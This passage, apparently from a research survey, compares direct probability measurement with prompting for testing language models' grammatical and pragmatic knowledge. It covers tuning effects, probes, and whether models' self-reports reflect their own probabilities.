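This supports the claim that messages matter, but it is poor evidence that the models have learned grammar, because two sentences that share nearly all their words would have similar probabilities even in a model that had learned no grammar.

People's judgements provide a better test. If the message cancels out within a pair, the differences in both log probability and people's ratings should reflect the error. Hu and colleagues took 1,883 English pairs from a linguistics journal and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. They dropped the pairs whose sentences differed most in spelling, because some had almost nothing in common, such as a sentence about bruised apples paired with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". For the remaining pairs, the difference in log probability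 correlated with the difference in ratings, which people had given to each sentence on its own. In English the correlation was weaker for pairs less alike in meaning, as the account predicts, but the Chinese pairs showed no clear trend.

The last prediction is that probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are not in pairs. Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences from five English collections and calculated how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. This figure, called the AUC, would be 0.5 for guessing. It never exceeded 0.75, although the same models ranked about 80% of minimal pairs correctly. A model can therefore separate pooled sentences poorly and still rank most pairs correctly. Poor separation doesn't show that the models have learned any grammar, because a model with none would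 also separate the sentences poorly.

Hu and colleagues find it puzzling that models almost always write grammatical text but separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences so badly. Their formula suggests that this can happen because some messages are much more common than others. With ε at 0.01, 99% of the text a model writes is grammatical, but a very common message with an error can still be more probable than a rare message without one.

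### Why a single cut-off fails

No cut-off on raw string probability can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, however good the model is. Suppose a faulty sentence has a probability of one in a billion. Since all probabilities add up to one, at most a billion strings can be that probable or more. But English sentences can be any length, so there are infinitely many grammatical ones, and all but at most a billion of them are less probable than the faulty one.

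Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, take the overlap as a reason to distrust probabilities altogether. They changed the endings of 50 ordinary sentences in four ways. For example, they changed "John was craving a glass of cold water" to end in "cold beer", "water cold", "cold tears" or "cold laptops". They measured how much each change raised the surprisal in eight models. They reasoned that if surprisal tracked grammar, "water cold" should stand out. But pragmatically odd endings, such as "cold tears", were about as surprising as the ungrammatical ones, and semantically odd endings, such as "cold laptops", were consistently more surprising.

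They compare the usual practice to judging how salty a dish is from a diner's face. Too much salt produces a look of disgust, but so does too much oregano. They also point out that Carina Kauf and colleagues use the same probabilities to measure whether a model prefers possible events ("The teacher bought the laptop") to impossible ones ("The laptop bought the teacher").

Leivada and colleagues are right that nobody can infer a grammatical error from high surprisal alone. We would expect their result from the formula above, since craving a glass of cold laptops is a very rare message. The result doesn't undermine well-made minimal pairs, in which the evaluator has already controlled for differences in meaning, but in a badly matched pair such a difference can affect the probabilities more than an error in grammar does.

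### Correcting for length and word frequency

When sentences differ in length, evaluators often divide each sentence's log probability by its number of tokens, which gives the mean log probability per token. This can change which sentence scores higher. Suppose one sentence has five tokens and a log probability of −20, and another has six tokens and a log probability of −21. The first has the higher total, but the second has the higher mean (−3.5 versus −4.0). If both sentences have the same number of tokens, dividing doesn't change their ranking. Because the choice of score can affect the result, an evaluator should make it before seeing the results.

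Word frequency needs another correction. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, subtracts the log probability that each word would have if we knew only how common it is:

SLOR(s) = (1/N) × [log P(s) − Σ log P(wₙ)]

Hu and colleagues show that this score is the average amount by which the context raises each word's log probability. Suppose "cat" makes up one word in 10,000 of all text and has a probability of 1 in 1,000 after "The". Suppose "ocelot" is a thousand times rarer, both overall and after "The". "The cat" is then a thousand times as probable as "The ocelot", but the context makes each noun ten times as probable as usual, so each adds ln 10 = 2.30 to the score before the division by N.

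Such corrections were meant to bring probabilities closer to people's ratings of single sentences. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews a series of experiments by Jey Han Lau and colleagues. In early work, scores from the best model, a recurrent network (an older design), correlated with human ratings at 0.53. The later models BERT and XLNet reached 0.70 to 0.74. For these two models, the best score was PenLP, which adjusts for length.

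In the pooled test by Hu and colleagues, mean log probability and SLOR did better than the other scores, but they too stayed at or below 0.75. Neither can remove the effect of the message. For example, "cold" and "laptops" are both common words, but SLOR cannot adjust for how unlikely a glass of cold laptops is.

A minimal pair already controls for most of this, since its sentences share nearly all their words, but the words that change can still differ in frequency. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025), which tests the English construction "let alone", addresses this by making the same change to a sentence with "let alone" and a matching one with "and". The change should do more harm to the "let alone" sentence, so the paper tests whether that sentence's SLOR falls further. Any effect of the changed words themselves should appear in both drops and largely cancel. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) addresses the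 separate concern of rare vocabulary by rebuilding BLiMP-style pairs with words of controlled frequency and testing whether models' preferences persist.

### Competition between wordings

A string also loses probability to other ways of saying the same thing. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about what a man should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is correct but not on the list, leaving so little for "whirlpool bath" that "puddle" can get a higher probability. They also report that GPT-3 picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but picks "Canada" when "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A."

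Their remedy is to divide each answer's probability by its baseline, the probability it has after a short generic prompt without the question:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | generic prompt)

For this set of questions, the generic prompt is "? the answer is:". Suppose "puddle" has a probability of 0.004 after the question and 0.002 after the generic prompt, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.001 and 0.00001. After the question, "puddle" is four times as probable as "whirlpool bath". But the question only doubles the probability of "puddle" relative to the generic prompt, and it makes "whirlpool bath" 100 times as probable, so "whirlpool bath", the right answer, gets the higher corrected score.

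The correction helped on most of their tests but hurt on some. The table shows the largest GPT-3's accuracy, in per cent, on four of the tests.

| Test | Raw probability | Mean log probability | Divided by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

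GPT-3 is an old model, but the choice of score alone changes its accuracy by up to 25 points between columns, so any single accuracy figure may be misleading.

A different design can avoid the problem. Holtzman and colleagues also reversed some items, scoring one fixed string after each possible answer. No answer could then lose probability by having more synonyms, and all the scoring methods did well. Minimal pairs have a similar advantage because both sentences compete with much the same alternatives.

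*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition can't change the answer if the strings outside the list have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. If two options have 0.55 and 0.25 and everything else has 0.20, the gap is 0.30, so an evaluator can rule out an effect from competition. The paper also reports that getting a model to put more probability on the listed options doesn't always make it more accurate.

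Prompts have this problem too when the evaluator reads the answer from token probabilities, because "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a leading space can be different tokens. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) keeps the format consistent, puts a space before the answer where natural text would have one, and repeats the test with several answer formats.

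### Grammaticality inside the model

Even when probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly, a model may still have information about grammaticality apart from likelihood. Two studies from 2026 looked for it in the hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes to produce its next-token distribution. Both used a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from those numbers.

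*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. It trained a probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the hidden state at the last token, then tested the probe on sentences devised by linguists, whose errors are much subtler. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe ranked about 84% of BLiMP pairs correctly, against 78% for mean log probability. The gain was larger without pairs. On CoLA, a collection of single sentences with acceptability labels, the AUC rose from about 0.69 to 0.82.

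With the same model, however, probability did better than the probe on pairs about ellipsis, ranking 86% correctly compared with 78%. The probe was also worse at telling plausible from implausible sentences, as one would hope for a measure of grammar. Across the six base models and three English collections, its scores correlated with log probability at only 0.09 to 0.47.

A weak correlation doesn't rule out that a probe relies partly on likelihood. Jane Li and Najoung Kim tested this with a simple probe in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*. They average the hidden states of grammatical sentences (μ₁) and ungrammatical sentences (μ₀) separately, and take the difference, θ = μ₁ − μ₀. To classify a new sentence, they subtract the overall mean from its hidden state to get x, and label the sentence grammatical if θ·x is greater than zero.

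They then built probes from misleading examples, in which the grammatical sentences came from the least probable fifth and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that had only learned to detect likelihood should now fail. The largest drop in accuracy among 25 models was 3.19 percentage points. Testing on implausible sentences lowered accuracy by 1.06 points on average. These are the strongest results against Katzir's view that the difference between grammatical and likely is "entirely foreign" to language models.

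The information is far from perfect, though. Li and Kim count a probe as successful if it beats one trained on shuffled labels by a significant margin of at least five points. Probes trained on examples from the linguistics literature succeeded on 13.4% of BLiMP's 67 sets for the smallest model and 94.0% for the largest. Even in the five models with the strongest signal, successful probes classified only about 67% of single English sentences correctly. When Li and Kim used the probe to rank pairs instead, it did up to 13.4 points worse than probability in small models and up to 6.9 points better in large ones.

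A model may encode a contrast that barely affects its output probabilities, so a failure to prefer the right sentence under direct measurement is not conclusive either. Answers to questions can miss the contrast too. *Implicit Representations* also gave its six models yes/no prompts with worked examples, and the probe was more accurate than the answers on every collection. But a probe needs access to the model's hidden states, and finding information there doesn't prove that the model uses it. Both studies left out chat models, so they don't show whether such a model draws on this information when asked about a sentence.

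## Which method is more accurate in larger and instruction-tuned models?

In 2023 Hu and Levy found that direct measurement was nearly always more accurate than asking, but they tested models that are now several generations old. On collections of English minimal pairs, large instruction-tuned models now usually score higher when asked whether each sentence is acceptable than when measured directly, sometimes by more than ten percentage points. In other languages, direct measurement is still mostly more accurate. Asking has gained ground partly because models answer better and partly because instruction tuning tends to make their sentence probabilities a worse guide to grammar.

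### Nine methods on the same pairs

Ide and colleagues compared nine methods on BLiMP and on CLiMP, a Chinese collection with 16 sets of 1,000 pairs. For each language, they tested six large open models from 2024, including base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-57B.

Three methods score the sentence alone, using its total log probability, its mean log probability per token, or PenLP, which corrects for length less strongly than the mean does. Three more apply the same scores to the sentence inside a template that describes it as grammatically acceptable. The seventh puts both sentences into one template, which describes sentence A as acceptable and sentence B as not, and checks which order is more probable. The last two are a forced-choice prompt and a yes/no prompt. Each template and prompt had five versions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the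 six models.

| Method | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Bare sentence, total log probability | 80.3 | 84.4 |
| Bare sentence, mean per token | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| Bare sentence, PenLP | 79.9 | 81.5 |
| Sentence in template, total log probability | 83.2 | 86.2 |
| Sentence in template, mean per token | 81.7 | 78.5 |
| Sentence in template, PenLP | 82.8 | 82.9 |
| Both sentences in one template | 65.9 | 63.5 |
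| Forced-choice prompt | 79.9 | 74.2 |
| Yes/no prompt | 84.4 | 80.7 |

Putting the sentence in a template raised the accuracy of the total log probability for every model in both languages. When the sentence comes last, the log probability of the whole string is

log P(template + s) = log P(template) + log P(s | template)

The first term is the same for both sentences and cancels, so the method compares how probable each sentence is after an announcement that it is acceptable. According to Hu and colleagues' account of string probability, the gap between a good and a bad sentence grows as errors become rarer. The announcement should lower the probability that the model assigns to errors.

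In English, the yes/no prompt was the best method for five of the six models. The exception was the base version of Llama-3, which scored 73.6% with this prompt, compared with 88.9% for the tuned version. But the base version of Qwen2 answered well without tuning, scoring 89.0%, slightly above the 88.6% that a majority vote of 20 crowd workers achieved on BLiMP. In Chinese, the template method was best for all six models, and the yes/no prompt was less accurate than even the bare-sentence method for five of them.

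The two leading methods are also better at different kinds of grammar. In English, the yes/no prompt did better on subject-verb agreement and on binding, which governs what words like "themselves" can refer to, while the template did better on ellipsis and quantifiers. Ide and colleagues found on BLiMP that sentence length did not explain this difference. They had suspected it because the yes/no prompt is much less sensitive to a difference in length between the two sentences.

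Combining the methods helps because they make different mistakes. With three votes from yes/no prompts and two from templates, Qwen2 reached 90.2% accuracy. But combining them can't correct errors they share. Both methods did badly on pairs whose sentences contain the same words in a different order, such as "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and "What did Rose hate reports and James find?" Average accuracy on such pairs was 71.6%, compared with 87.9% on the rest. People were also less accurate on these pairs, but only by about seven points.

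The study design partly explains the weak result for forced choice. Ide and colleagues showed each pair once, in random order, and found that some models favoured a particular letter. Random order stops this bias from raising a model's score, but the bias still causes errors. Averaging over both orders could have prevented many of them.

### The case for probabilities in small models

Earlier in 2024, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues had favoured direct measurement in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*. They tested whether models prefer plausible events to implausible ones, using pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". They ran the test on base and tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with 7 billion parameters.

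Every model ranked between 71% and 97% of the pairs correctly by log probability, depending on the set. The prompts were much less reliable. Falcon and MPT answered at chance on all four prompts, and Mistral did well on some and badly on others. People were still more accurate than log probability on the hardest set, at 95% compared with 82% for the best model.

That set contained the pairs in which two people swap roles, as the nanny and the boy do. On these pairs, tuning lowered Mistral's accuracy by log probability from 82% to 73% but raised its accuracy with the best forced-choice prompt from 63% to 84%. Kauf and colleagues took this as a sign that prompting is brittle, since the same prompt failed in the other models. That was a fair reading of three small model families. They warned that larger models might behave differently, and later results from much larger models do look like tuned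 Mistral's.

Their second experiment tested where in a sentence to measure probability. "The girl had a little beak" is odd unless we have just read that the girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween. In 90% to 99% of cases, the models gave words like "beak" a higher probability after a sentence like the canary one than after one like a sentence about a cute child. When Kauf and colleagues compared the probability of the whole sentence instead, the figure fell to between 76% and 84%. The models adjusted to the unexpected word and sometimes gave the words after it a higher probability than in the sensible context, so the whole-sentence score hid part of the effect. An evaluator who knows which word matters can avoid this by scoring that word alone.

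### Larger models and rarer words

Tyrone White and Yuki Arase compared methods on much newer models when they built *FreqBLiMP*, released in September 2026. They regenerated all 67 sets of BLiMP three times, with common, rare and very rare content words, which gave 201,000 pairs. The common words occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words of text, and the very rare ones 0.02 to 0.16 times. One pair with very rare words contrasts "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" with the same sentence containing "lolled", a verb that doesn't take an object.

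They scored each pair by the probabilities of the bare sentences, by the probabilities of the sentences in the template that Ide and colleagues used, and by a yes/no prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three word-frequency bands.

| Model | Bare sentence | Template | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base models** | | | |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 77.3 | 78.8 | 52.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.1 | 80.7 | 73.0 |
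| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.9 | 79.5 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.9 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.4 | 80.0 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.3 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.6 | 79.5 | 85.9 |
| **Tuned models** | | | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.9 | 66.2 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.4 | 81.1 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.2 | 78.0 | 87.2 |

The base models average 76.8% with the bare sentence and 76.7% with the yes/no prompt, but only because the small Gemma 4 E4B answered the prompt at close to chance. Without it, the averages are 76.7% and 80.7%. Size alone doesn't determine which method is more accurate, because Mistral 7B did worse with the prompt while Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B did better. Song and colleagues had found that prompting becomes more accurate near 70 billion parameters, but that point evidently varies with the model family and the test.

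All three tuned models in the table scored much higher when asked than when their probabilities were read, but the gain depends on size. Tuned Qwen2.5 7B scored 73.9% by probability and 78.7% by yes/no question, both lower than its base version's scores.

These scores should not be judged against a ceiling of 100%. Three native speakers judged a sample of 720 pairs, and at least two of them chose the intended sentence in 82.4% of cases. The speakers often could not decide, especially when they didn't know the words.

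The choice of method also affects what we learn about rare words. One BLiMP set tests whether a verb can appear without its object. When very rare words replaced common ones, accuracy on this set fell from 87.0% to 72.6% with the yes/no prompt, but only from 66.6% to 65.0% with sentence probability. An evaluator who used only probabilities would have concluded that rare words make no difference here, although by that measure the models were already doing badly with common words. On a set testing regular plural agreement, by contrast, accuracy fell by nearly four points with sentence probability and did not fall with the yes/no prompt.

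### What tuning does to the probabilities

Tuned Gemma 4 31B has the largest gap in the table between the two methods. It scored 58.9% by the probability of the bare sentence and 88.3% by prompting. Its base version scored 77.4% by bare-sentence probability. White and Arase suggest that after tuning, this probability may depend less on grammar and more on what suits a dialogue and on other preferences learned in tuning.

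The sizes of the differences in log probability fit this account. The base version of Gemma 4 31B favoured the grammatical sentence by 2.75 on average, and the tuned version still favoured it by 2.33. The average preference shrank by only 15%, while accuracy fell by more than 18 points. That can happen if the differences became much more spread out, and if they followed a bell curve, their spread would have nearly tripled. Tuning seems to have added large influences on log probability that are unrelated to grammar.

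In White and Arase's results, tuning usually lowers accuracy by sentence probability, but the effect varies a lot from one model family to another. Qwen2.5 72B lost only 1.4 points, and Llama 3.1 70B rose slightly, from 75.3% to 76.4%, although White and Arase write that tuning consistently lowers accuracy.

A wider sample supports this general trend. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) used sentence probability to compare 42 models on minimal pairs testing agreement in 101 languages. After allowing for size and model family, tuned models scored 3.3 points lower than base models.

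A missing chat template can't fully explain why tuned models lose accuracy. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) scored tuned models inside their own chat templates, using the same 101 languages, and the largest model in each of the six families still lost accuracy. Gemma 4 31B again lost the most, dropping from 85.6% to 76.1%. Its new errors in English included preferring "Many details remains to be worked out" to the version with "remain".

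Chen and Jumelet also compared results on individual pairs before and after tuning. Gemma 4 31B went from right to wrong on 14.5% of them and from wrong to right on 2.9%. The base model's preference tended to be weaker on the pairs that became wrong, with a median difference in log probability of 5.0, compared with 8.0 for those that stayed right. We would expect this if tuning adds influences unrelated to grammar, since a weak preference is easier to overturn. The developers haven't published their tuning procedures, so outsiders can't tell which part is responsible.

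### The gap across 101 languages

Chen and Jumelet wanted to know how much grammatical knowledge a model has but fails to express in its answers. They measured this with a simple subtraction:

gap = accuracy by direct measurement − accuracy when asked

The prompt asked the model to choose which of two sentences was grammatically correct in the language being tested. In the seven languages with the most text on the web, including English, Russian and Spanish, the gap fell from 0.473 at 1 billion parameters to 0.070 at 27 billion for the base versions of Gemma 3, and from 0.228 to 0.038 for the instruction-tuned versions. A model that answers at chance scores 0.5, so the gap can hardly be larger than 0.5, and the smallest base model was close to that limit.

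In the languages with the least text, the gap for tuned Gemma 3 was small at every size, 0.035 for the smallest model and 0.047 for the largest. Accuracy by direct measurement was close to chance in these languages, so the models had little knowledge that prompting could have failed to reveal. The small gap therefore doesn't show that they can express what they know.

A gap can also close or become negative because direct measurement gets worse. The table shows this for Gemma 4 31B, with results averaged over all 101 languages.

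| Gemma 4 31B | Direct, % | Asked, % | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 85.6 | 84.4 | 0.012 |
| Tuned | 76.1 | 82.3 | −0.062 |

Tuning made the model's answers slightly less accurate and its probabilities much less accurate. A reader who saw only the bottom row could wrongly conclude that tuning had improved the answers, so a comparison of methods in a tuned model should include the base version where one exists. Here, the base model's probabilities were the most accurate of the four measurements.

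Of the six families' largest tuned models, only Gemma 4 31B did better when prompted. Direct measurement was ahead by 0.219 for Llama 3 8B and by about two points for Qwen 3.5 35B. These results look less favourable to prompting than those from *FreqBLiMP*, but the tests differ in several ways. Direct measurement handles agreement very well, with base models averaging almost 98% in the best-resourced languages. Chen and Jumelet also showed each pair in only one order, so a model's tendency to answer "1" could lower its accuracy, as it could in the forced-choice test by Ide and colleagues.

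They also improved the direct measurement by starting with a line such as "The following is a sentence in German", written in that language. This raised average accuracy by about two points for both base and tuned models. Because the line doesn't mention grammar, some of the benefit of the template that Ide and colleagues recommend may come from giving the model any suitable context, rather than from the word "acceptable".

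### Stress that depends on context

Pasternak tested how stress affects sentences with "only", which is quite different from the grammar in BLiMP. In speech, the stressed word can change what such a sentence means. "Lucy only SWAM yesterday" means that swimming was all she did, and "Lucy only swam YESTERDAY" means that she swam on no other day. Both are good English, and we can tell which one fits only from the context.

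The test had 282 hand-written pairs of this kind. Besides "only", they covered answers to questions, sentences with "too", adverbs such as "usually", and two sorts of contrast. For example, "Phil gave a book to the senator" should stress "senator", not "book", when it answers "Who did Phil give a book to?" Pasternak marked the stress in eight common ways, including capitals, bold and italics, which made 2,256 pairs. All 17 models were tuned, and they had between 600 million and 35 billion parameters.

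The direct measurement was the sentence's probability as part of the model's reply, with the context given either as the user's message or as the start of that reply. The prompts showed the model the context and either one sentence or both. The forced-choice and yes/no prompts each had two versions. Each forced-choice item was run in both orders, and the two results were added to give the score.

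All 17 models did better than chance when measured by sentence probability, so even the smallest had learned something about stress. In small models, probabilities were more accurate than both kinds of prompt. Forced choice improved with model size and produced the three best results in the experiment. Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3% with one forced-choice prompt and 91.7% with the other, and Qwen3.5 27B reached 91.3%. But forced choice was significantly more accurate than probabilities in only five of the 34 combinations of model and prompt, four of them with Gemma 4 models.

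Pasternak attributes these cases to how rarely a model writes such text. An assistant seldom puts a word in bold without a reason, and nothing else in these contexts was marked. Direct measurement shows how likely the model is to write the marked sentence. In a prompt, that sentence is already part of the input, so it matters less that the model would hardly ever produce it. Forced choice also helps by placing the two sentences side by side, which makes it clear what the model should compare.

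Both sentences in a pair contain the marking, so if it made both equally improbable, the effect would cancel. It can cause errors only if the model assigns the marking a higher probability in one position than in the other for reasons unrelated to the context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the context favours stress on "yesterday" by 1.0 in log probability, but the model favours marking "swam" by 1.5 regardless of context. The wrong sentence then scores 0.5 higher in the direct measurement, even though the context had the right effect.

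### Random markers

If unusual text is the problem, making the text more unusual should lower the accuracy of probabilities more than that of forced choice. Pasternak tested this by replacing the usual markers with ten random strings of symbols, each placed before the stressed word and reversed after it, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday".

Accuracy generally fell, but probabilities still beat chance in every model, so the models must have learned something about stress that doesn't depend on familiar signs such as capitals. For nearly every model, forced choice lost less accuracy than probabilities did. Forced choice was significantly better in twelve combinations, up from five.

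Reading probabilities was often more accurate than forced choice with ordinary markers, so its accuracy had more room to fall. Pasternak controlled for this by using each item's accuracy with ordinary markers to predict its accuracy with random ones, and forced choice still had an advantage. This is better evidence for the explanation than the high scores in the first experiment, because the models and sentences stayed the same and only the markers changed.

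Instruction tuning may also explain the wide gaps for Gemma 4 in the first experiment. Among the largest versions of the models that White and Arase or Chen and Jumelet tested, tuning harmed the probabilities of Gemma 4 31B the most, and the sentences in those studies contained no unusual markers. Pasternak tested no base models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of unusual text from the general effect of tuning.

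The materials also had a small flaw. When Pasternak removed the contexts, larger models still scored slightly above chance, probably because some words are more natural to stress than others. Scores with the context were much higher, so this flaw cannot explain the main result.

### Forced choice or yes/no?

In Pasternak's experiments, forced choice generally beat yes/no, and with random markers the yes/no prompts were close to chance. Ide and colleagues found the opposite on grammar. Order explains some of the difference, since Pasternak used both orders and Ide and colleagues used one. The materials probably matter too. "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is grammatical and true, so a model could reasonably call it acceptable even after the wrong question, whereas "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" is ungrammatical whatever comes before it. Pasternak also acknowledges that better yes/no prompts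 might have scored higher.

Forced choice can work very well on ordinary grammar. Liu and Reiter (2026), in *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, gave newer models the sentences from the linguistics journal that Qiu and colleagues had used with ChatGPT. Each model judged each of the 1,184 sentence pairs 50 times. People chose the sentence that linguists prefer about 93% of the time, and most of the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so more often. Changing the instructions made little difference. These results show that a large tuned model's answers can be accurate enough to use, but not which method is better, because Liu and Reiter did not measure probabilities. Some of the sentences had also been in print for years, so the models may have seen them in training along with the linguists' verdicts.

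### Does unusual text always favour asking?

Pasternak studied only one phenomenon and suggests testing other text that models seldom write, such as nonsense sentences, non-standard dialects and plainly false statements. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support from another area of meaning. It tested scalar inferences, such as taking "some" to mean "not all", and reports lower accuracy for direct measurement than for prompts in nearly all models and settings. But it defines accuracy as the proportion of TRUE responses, so a general tendency towards "true" could also raise the scores.

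The rare words in *FreqBLiMP* are evidence against a simple version of the idea. Like random markers, they make a sentence much less probable, but they reduced the accuracy of yes/no answers more than that of sentence probability. Between the common and the very rare words, the base models lost 3.4 points by yes/no and 1.5 points by sentence probability. The tuned models showed the same pattern.

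A model can ignore what a random marker looks like and still identify which word it surrounds. But to judge a sentence with rare words, such as "Splicers weren't flounced", it has to know that "flounce" doesn't normally take an object, and putting the sentence in a question doesn't supply that knowledge. White and Arase also didn't use a forced-choice prompt, the kind that held up best with random markers. Until someone tests one on rare words, Pasternak's explanation is best supported for text that is unusual in its form.

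## When a model answers, is it reporting its own probabilities?

Large tuned models often judge sentences more accurately when asked than when their probabilities are read directly, but an accurate answer may not reflect the model's preferences when it writes. Suppose a model nearly always writes "It's me" but picks "It is I" when asked which is correct, because its training text included old-fashioned grammar guides. The answer would be right by those guides' standard, but it would mislead anyone trying to predict what the model will write.

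Whether a model's answers are correct is therefore a separate question from whether they reveal its own preferences. Researchers call a self-report introspective when it draws on information about the speaker's internal state that an outsider lacks. Song and colleagues tested whether models' answers about language are introspective in this sense, treating each model's own probabilities as its internal state.

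### Comparing a model with its near-twins

They tested 21 open models, with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, on 1,048 minimal pairs, 670 from BLiMP and 378 from a linguistics journal. For each pair, they measured how strongly the model preferred one sentence over the other, once from its probabilities and once from its answers. Some of their eight prompts asked which sentence the model was more likely to produce, which is about as close as a question can get to asking for its probabilities.

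Every model beat chance with both methods, with prompting ahead only from 70 billion parameters up. But the two methods often disagreed about individual pairs. Song and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement we would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was around 0.25 across models and prompts. In a hypothetical case where each method is right on 85% of pairs, the two would agree on 74.5% of pairs (0.85² + 0.15²) if their errors were unrelated. With a kappa of 0.25, they would agree on about 81%, mostly because both are usually right.

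Low agreement doesn't rule out introspection, since a report can be genuine but noisy. The main test was therefore whether a model's answers match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. A model could pass this test without introspection. If one model learned from British text and another from American text, the British model's answers would match its own probabilities better because the same text shaped both. The model used for comparison should be as similar as possible to the one being tested. The OLMo-2 family includes nearly identical models that learned from the same data in a different order, set by a random seed.

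Song and colleagues kept only the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because we can learn little about any one model from pairs that every model gets right. They then correlated each model's answers with every model's probabilities, including its own. The correlation never exceeded 0.25, even when the answers and probabilities came from the same model, so the two measures shared at most about 6% of their variation.

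A second experiment tested word prediction with four sets of 1,000 items, each with a beginning and two possible last words. For example, "Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their" could end in "base" or "untrained". Two sets came from Wikipedia and recent news. The other two contained nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no right answer, so the methods could not agree simply because both were correct.

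The table shows how strongly the OLMo models' answers correlated with probabilities from other OLMo models and from the same model.

| Material | Another OLMo model's probabilities | The model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 294 pairs | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| Grammar, all 1,048 pairs | 0.362 | 0.363 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | 0.361 |
| News | 0.395 | 0.398 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | 0.161 |
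| Random words | 0.180 | 0.188 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but even if a model did report its own preferences, its answers would match them only slightly better than they matched a very similar model's. Suppose the answers are the model's own preferences plus random noise, and correlate with those preferences at r. If another model's preferences correlate with the first model's at s, the answers should correlate with the other model's preferences at r × s. With r = 0.36, and s = 0.98 as an invented value for two OLMo models, that is 0.353. The difference is 0.007, about the same as the table shows for Wikipedia, so a model could easily be reporting its own preferences noisily without this comparison detecting it.

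Less similar models provide a better test. Song and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts how well one model's answers match another's probabilities from the models' similarity s and how they are related. For the 294 grammar pairs, its coefficients imply a match of 0.135 with a model's own probabilities and 0.134 with those of an unrelated model at s = 0.5. If the answers were noisy copies of the model's own preferences, the second figure would be about half the first. Unrelated models' probabilities also matched the answers better than similarity alone would predict in all four word-prediction sets. The answers seem to draw mainly on knowledge that different models share, though the model's own probabilities may contribute a little.

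Song and colleagues acknowledge that their result is null and that larger, closed models might do better. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes the result as a finding about "some (smaller) models", which understates its scope, since one of the models had 405 billion parameters. An analysis of only the models with at least 70 billion parameters also found no advantage, but it included few models, and no two were nearly identical.

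### Self-prediction after fine-tuning

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, did find an advantage in models they had trained to answer questions about their own hypothetical output. One question gives the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asks what the second character of the model's response would be, so a model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

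Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on such questions about its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on questions about Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%). Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, because its accuracy levelled off at 35.2%.

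Song and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from Binder and colleagues' result. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behaviour, and they didn't control for how similar the models were, beyond giving them the same fine-tuning data. Llama and GPT-4o differ in far more than a random seed, so Llama may have started with knowledge that made its own behaviour easier to learn.

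That objection applies less to another of the experiments. Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it behaved. This second round of training included no questions about the model's own behaviour. Afterwards, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. The predictions must have depended on something that changed along with the behaviour.

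Binder and colleagues propose that the model simulates its own response and then works out the property it was asked about. This would explain why their models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that simulation would give a model privileged access to itself, but they reserve the word "introspection" for cases where a model represents its own internal states as such. An evaluator can be less strict, because an answer that comes from simulating the model's response still shows what the model would write.

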